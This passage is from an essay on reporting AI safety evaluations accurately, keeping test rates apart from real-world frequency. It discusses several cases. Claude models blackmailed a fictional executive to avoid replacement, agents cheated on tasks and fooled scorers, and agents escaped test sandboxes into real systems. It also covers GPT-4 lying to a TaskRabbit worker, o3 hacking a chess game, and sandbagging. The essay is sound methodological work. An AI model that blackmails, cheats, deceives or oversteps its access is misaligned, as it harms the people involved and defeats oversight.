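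| Dunn, quoted by thezvi | Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" | Capability |
| Green | Blackmail "in 84% of test scenarios" | Frequency in the test |
| The Jerusalem Post | Misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios" | Frequency in the test, with the wrong unit |

Only Anthropic made a claim about real use. None of the others in the table explicitly presented 96% as a forecast, but some made it easy to mistake for one. Nolan's headline doesn't mention a test, so a threat against a fictional engineer sounds like something that happened at Anthropic. The summary below the headline does include the words "fictional test", and Dunn's question also concerned a test scenario. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", a forecast that no blackmail test could support.

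The Jerusalem Post applied the 96% figure to scenarios, but it refers to repeated runs of a single scenario. Misconduct in 96% of scenarios would be much stronger evidence, because it could hardly depend on a quirk in one story. The mistake therefore exaggerates both the strength of the evidence and the frequency of the behaviour.

The researchers deserve some of the blame. They did report near the top that they knew of no real cases, and they wrote in their conclusion that the results didn't suggest models blackmail people spontaneously. Fortune (2025) repeated their warning that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. But they had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so 96% is closer to a maximum than to an average. Their first chart showed five models, all with rates of at least 79%, while the rates for GPT-4o (15%)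 and Qwen3-235B (9%) appeared much further down. They also called the pattern across companies a sign of "a more fundamental risk", where a toxicologist would have written "hazard".

Even a headline can state the test conditions. PYMNTS included "if cornered" in its headline, and the title *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving* describes the forced choice.

A date would help too. According to Green, the May result caused alarm around the world nine months after Anthropic published it. Anthropic had released newer models by then, but a rate reported without a date or model version looks current.

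### Rankings by cheating rate

The confusion was clearer in December 2026, when Gray Swan's tracker ranked models by how much they cheat. Gray Swan describes the measure as "how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks", but the number comes from runs of 25 scenarios that its researchers wrote.

Cawley's TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are "far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks". *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, began with companies' growing reliance on AI agents before reporting that these models had a much lower probability of cheating. From this coverage, a manager could easily conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on 0.8% of the company's own tasks.

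The real rate could be very different. If every test scenario offers a tempting shortcut but only 1 in 50 of a company's tasks does, an agent that cheats in 4.1% of test runs would cheat on about 0.08% of the company's tasks. If the company's shortcuts were more tempting than Gray Swan's, the rate would be higher. The ranking of the models is more likely to carry over to the company's tasks than the percentages are, because all the models faced the same scenarios.

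Cawley's headline also includes a warning that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. A cheating rate on low-stakes tasks can't establish this prediction about other settings, though it may well be true.

Faisal wrote that Astra cheated in "0.8% of scenarios", which would be a fifth of one scenario. Like The Jerusalem Post, Faisal confused runs with scenarios. But Faisal also gave more context than most readers of a ranking get, including a confidence interval and a warning that a low score "is no safety certificate".

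The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been more careful in July. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating, said the word didn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and described its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It also acknowledged that models that described their cheating as permitted might have misunderstood the rules. Constantin reported that GPT-5.4 "cheated 14.1% of the time" over 475 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* kept "tried to" and named the cybersecurity tests in its headline.

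In August the institute reported further tests, in which agents took unauthorized actions and one attempted to trick a person into running malicious code. Headlines ranged from *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) to *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026). Scientific American gave one article two titles. The version for search engines was *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker), while the title on the page described agents as having gone "rogue" again and did not mention safety tests.

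### Dismissing a result because the test was contrived

Some people make the opposite mistake and conclude that a behaviour is not a hazard because researchers had to contrive a scenario to see it. That treats a low or unknown risk as proof that harm can't happen, much like taking IARC's Group 3 to mean that an agent is safe.

This mistake is harder to document, because people who dismiss a result seldom write about it at length. In the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, apparently one of the study's researchers gives a good reason why nobody had seen such blackmail in real use. Agents at the time often couldn't send emails or act without a person's approval. Exposure was therefore low, but companies can quickly change an agent's permissions.

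*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests but asks for research on how likely the behaviour they elicit is in the real world. It proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards extreme actions, so that researchers could compare their prompts with those businesses write. The comparison would help show whether a scenario applies a high dose of ordinary pressure or a kind of pressure that never occurs in practice.

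A chess experiment shows why dismissing a finding can be a mistake. The research group Palisade told models to beat a chess program that they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs, and argues that the same kind of behaviour later appeared with real stakes.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. MeriTalk calls it the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations, also in connection with cybersecurity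 tests.

These incidents don't make 88% a good estimate of anything outside chess, and they happened during evaluations. But they show that models can break rules to reach a goal, so it was a mistake to rule out that hazard because the chess game was artificial.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic about its three incidents. In September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company still hadn't said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container. This was a better question than most politicians have asked, because it concerned frequency outside a staged scenario. The answer would be much more useful if it also included how many tasks those models had carried out. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the research group METR, also lacks a task count. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly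 acted against a user's intention, which is good evidence that this happens but doesn't show how often.

### The ape-language critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of research on AI scheming is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, which later ran the cheating tests. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers took such anecdotes as evidence of real language. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

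Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a famous story from the safety document for GPT-4, the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also find that many studies lack a proper control condition. The chess researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacks, though these might just have been bad moves. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The model did so, but this might only show that models follow instructions.

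Another complaint is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so a sinister story can make ordinary behaviour look like a plot. Nobody would worry if a model was supposed to recommend one dessert, read that another was better, and wavered between them. But if its instructions conflict over whether to shut down, researchers may describe the same wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown.

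The last complaint is about language that attributes intentions to models. Lynch and colleagues, for example, wrote that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster isn't evidence that the actor is violent.

Not all of this applies to the blackmail study, and they acknowledge that their criticisms don't fit every paper. The study had a control condition, in which no model blackmailed anyone. It also included a version without an assigned goal, which helps to test whether the models were just doing what they had been told. In that version, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, so following its assigned goal could explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 96% to 86%, so following the goal explains little of its behaviour. But either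 model might still have been playing a part in a story. Lynch and colleagues raised a similar possibility, that the emails put the affair and the shutdown so close together that this might have pushed a model to use both.

The complaint about language is reasonable for scientists, but the wording may matter less to the public than critics fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States who had read about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views, while a separate set of articles about catastrophic dangers did change people's views. The experiment covered a single session and didn't test whether readers confuse hazard with risk, but it suggests that removing words such as "willing" won't be enough to prevent alarm.

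Defenders of these demonstrations reply that one well-documented case is enough to show something is possible. In an earlier study, a model traded on inside information and then lied about it. Its researchers called the result "an existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be an honest mistake, and only a repeated pattern would suggest cheating.

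One reliable log of a blackmail email establishes that a model can send one, but not that the model schemes. The harm to the victim is the same whether the email came from a stable tendency or a fluke. The log must also be complete enough to rule out human help, which the TaskRabbit story wasn't.

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipated the objection that scheming could be so catastrophic that any sign of it should count. They reply that the stakes shouldn't change how anyone judges the evidence, and the Navigation Guide takes the same approach. When the stakes are high, there is good reason to act on weaker evidence, but that evidence still shouldn't be described as strong.

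Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. The critics concede that ability alone creates some risk, but argue that it is a different order of risk if the model follows instructions. That argument is less reassuring when the person giving the instructions is malicious. The critics also accept that models improve quickly and that waiting to run every control could make a study much less useful, but they think researchers have gone too far in favour of speed.

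Many of these criticisms concern the strength of the evidence, not the confusion of hazard with risk. As with glyphosate, it helps to separate the two kinds of dispute because they need different remedies. Careful reporting can't fix a study that counted bad chess moves as hacks, or one in which researchers told the model to underperform. Somebody has to recount the hacks in the first and run a new experiment for the second.

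When critics object to the 96% blackmail rate because the scenario was unlike ordinary work, they are questioning what the rate measures rather than the quality of the evidence. Even if ten independent teams all got 96%, it would still not be the rate of blackmail in real use. The remedy is to report the test conditions with the rate, and to sample real logs if anyone wants to know the risk.

### A reporting template

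A report of an AI finding should have five parts: the claim, the strength of each evidence stream, the conditions under which the behaviour appeared, what anyone knows about its frequency in use, and what nobody has tested. Here is a version for the blackmail finding, with the provisional ratings it received earlier:

| Part | Blackmail under threat of replacement |
|---|---|
| Claim | A model that handles a company's email blackmails someone more often after learning that the company is about to replace it. |
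| Strength of evidence | Deployment: inadequate. Test: limited. Mechanistic: inadequate. Grade: not classifiable. |
| Conditions | A fictional company in a 2025 study of 16 models. The model knew of an executive's affair, could send emails without approval and seemed to have no other way to protect its goal. The researchers had adjusted the prompts to encourage misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and in 37 of 100 when its instructions forbade using personal affairs as leverage. With no threat and no conflict of goals, no model used blackmail. |
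| Frequency in use | Unknown. In June 2025 the researchers knew of no real case, but they did not report how many real uses anyone had checked. |
| Not tested | Whether the threat has the same effect in a scenario by an independent team, and how often agents in real use meet these conditions. |

The report should include the frequency row even when the entry is "unknown". Without that row, readers will probably treat the test rate as the frequency, because it is the only number they have.

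A report should also give the model versions and the date. In a later post, Anthropic noted substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. The same post describes harmful behaviour by models in other simulated deployments, so a good result on the published scenario isn't enough to show that the hazard has gone. The newer findings are individual case studies, and a report on them should make clear that they don't provide a rate.

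Few people will read the whole table, so the short summary has to be accurate by itself. A misleading one might be:

> AI models resort to blackmail up to 96% of the time when threatened with shutdown.

The number is genuine, but "AI models" hides the fact that some models rarely or never did it. "Of the time" could refer to ordinary use. The threat of shutdown also wasn't the only pressure behind the 96%, because the model had a conflicting goal as well. A more accurate summary would be:

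> In a staged test that left it few alternatives, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers knew of no real cases, and nobody has measured how often this happens in real use.

It would be equally misleading to write that the blackmail is nothing to worry about because it happened only in an artificial test. The test was artificial, but it can't show that the blackmail is no cause for concern.

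The accurate summary is more than twice as long as the misleading one, and an editor may have room for only a dozen words. In that case, the summary should leave out the number rather than the conditions, as in "Some AI models used blackmail in a test that limited their options."
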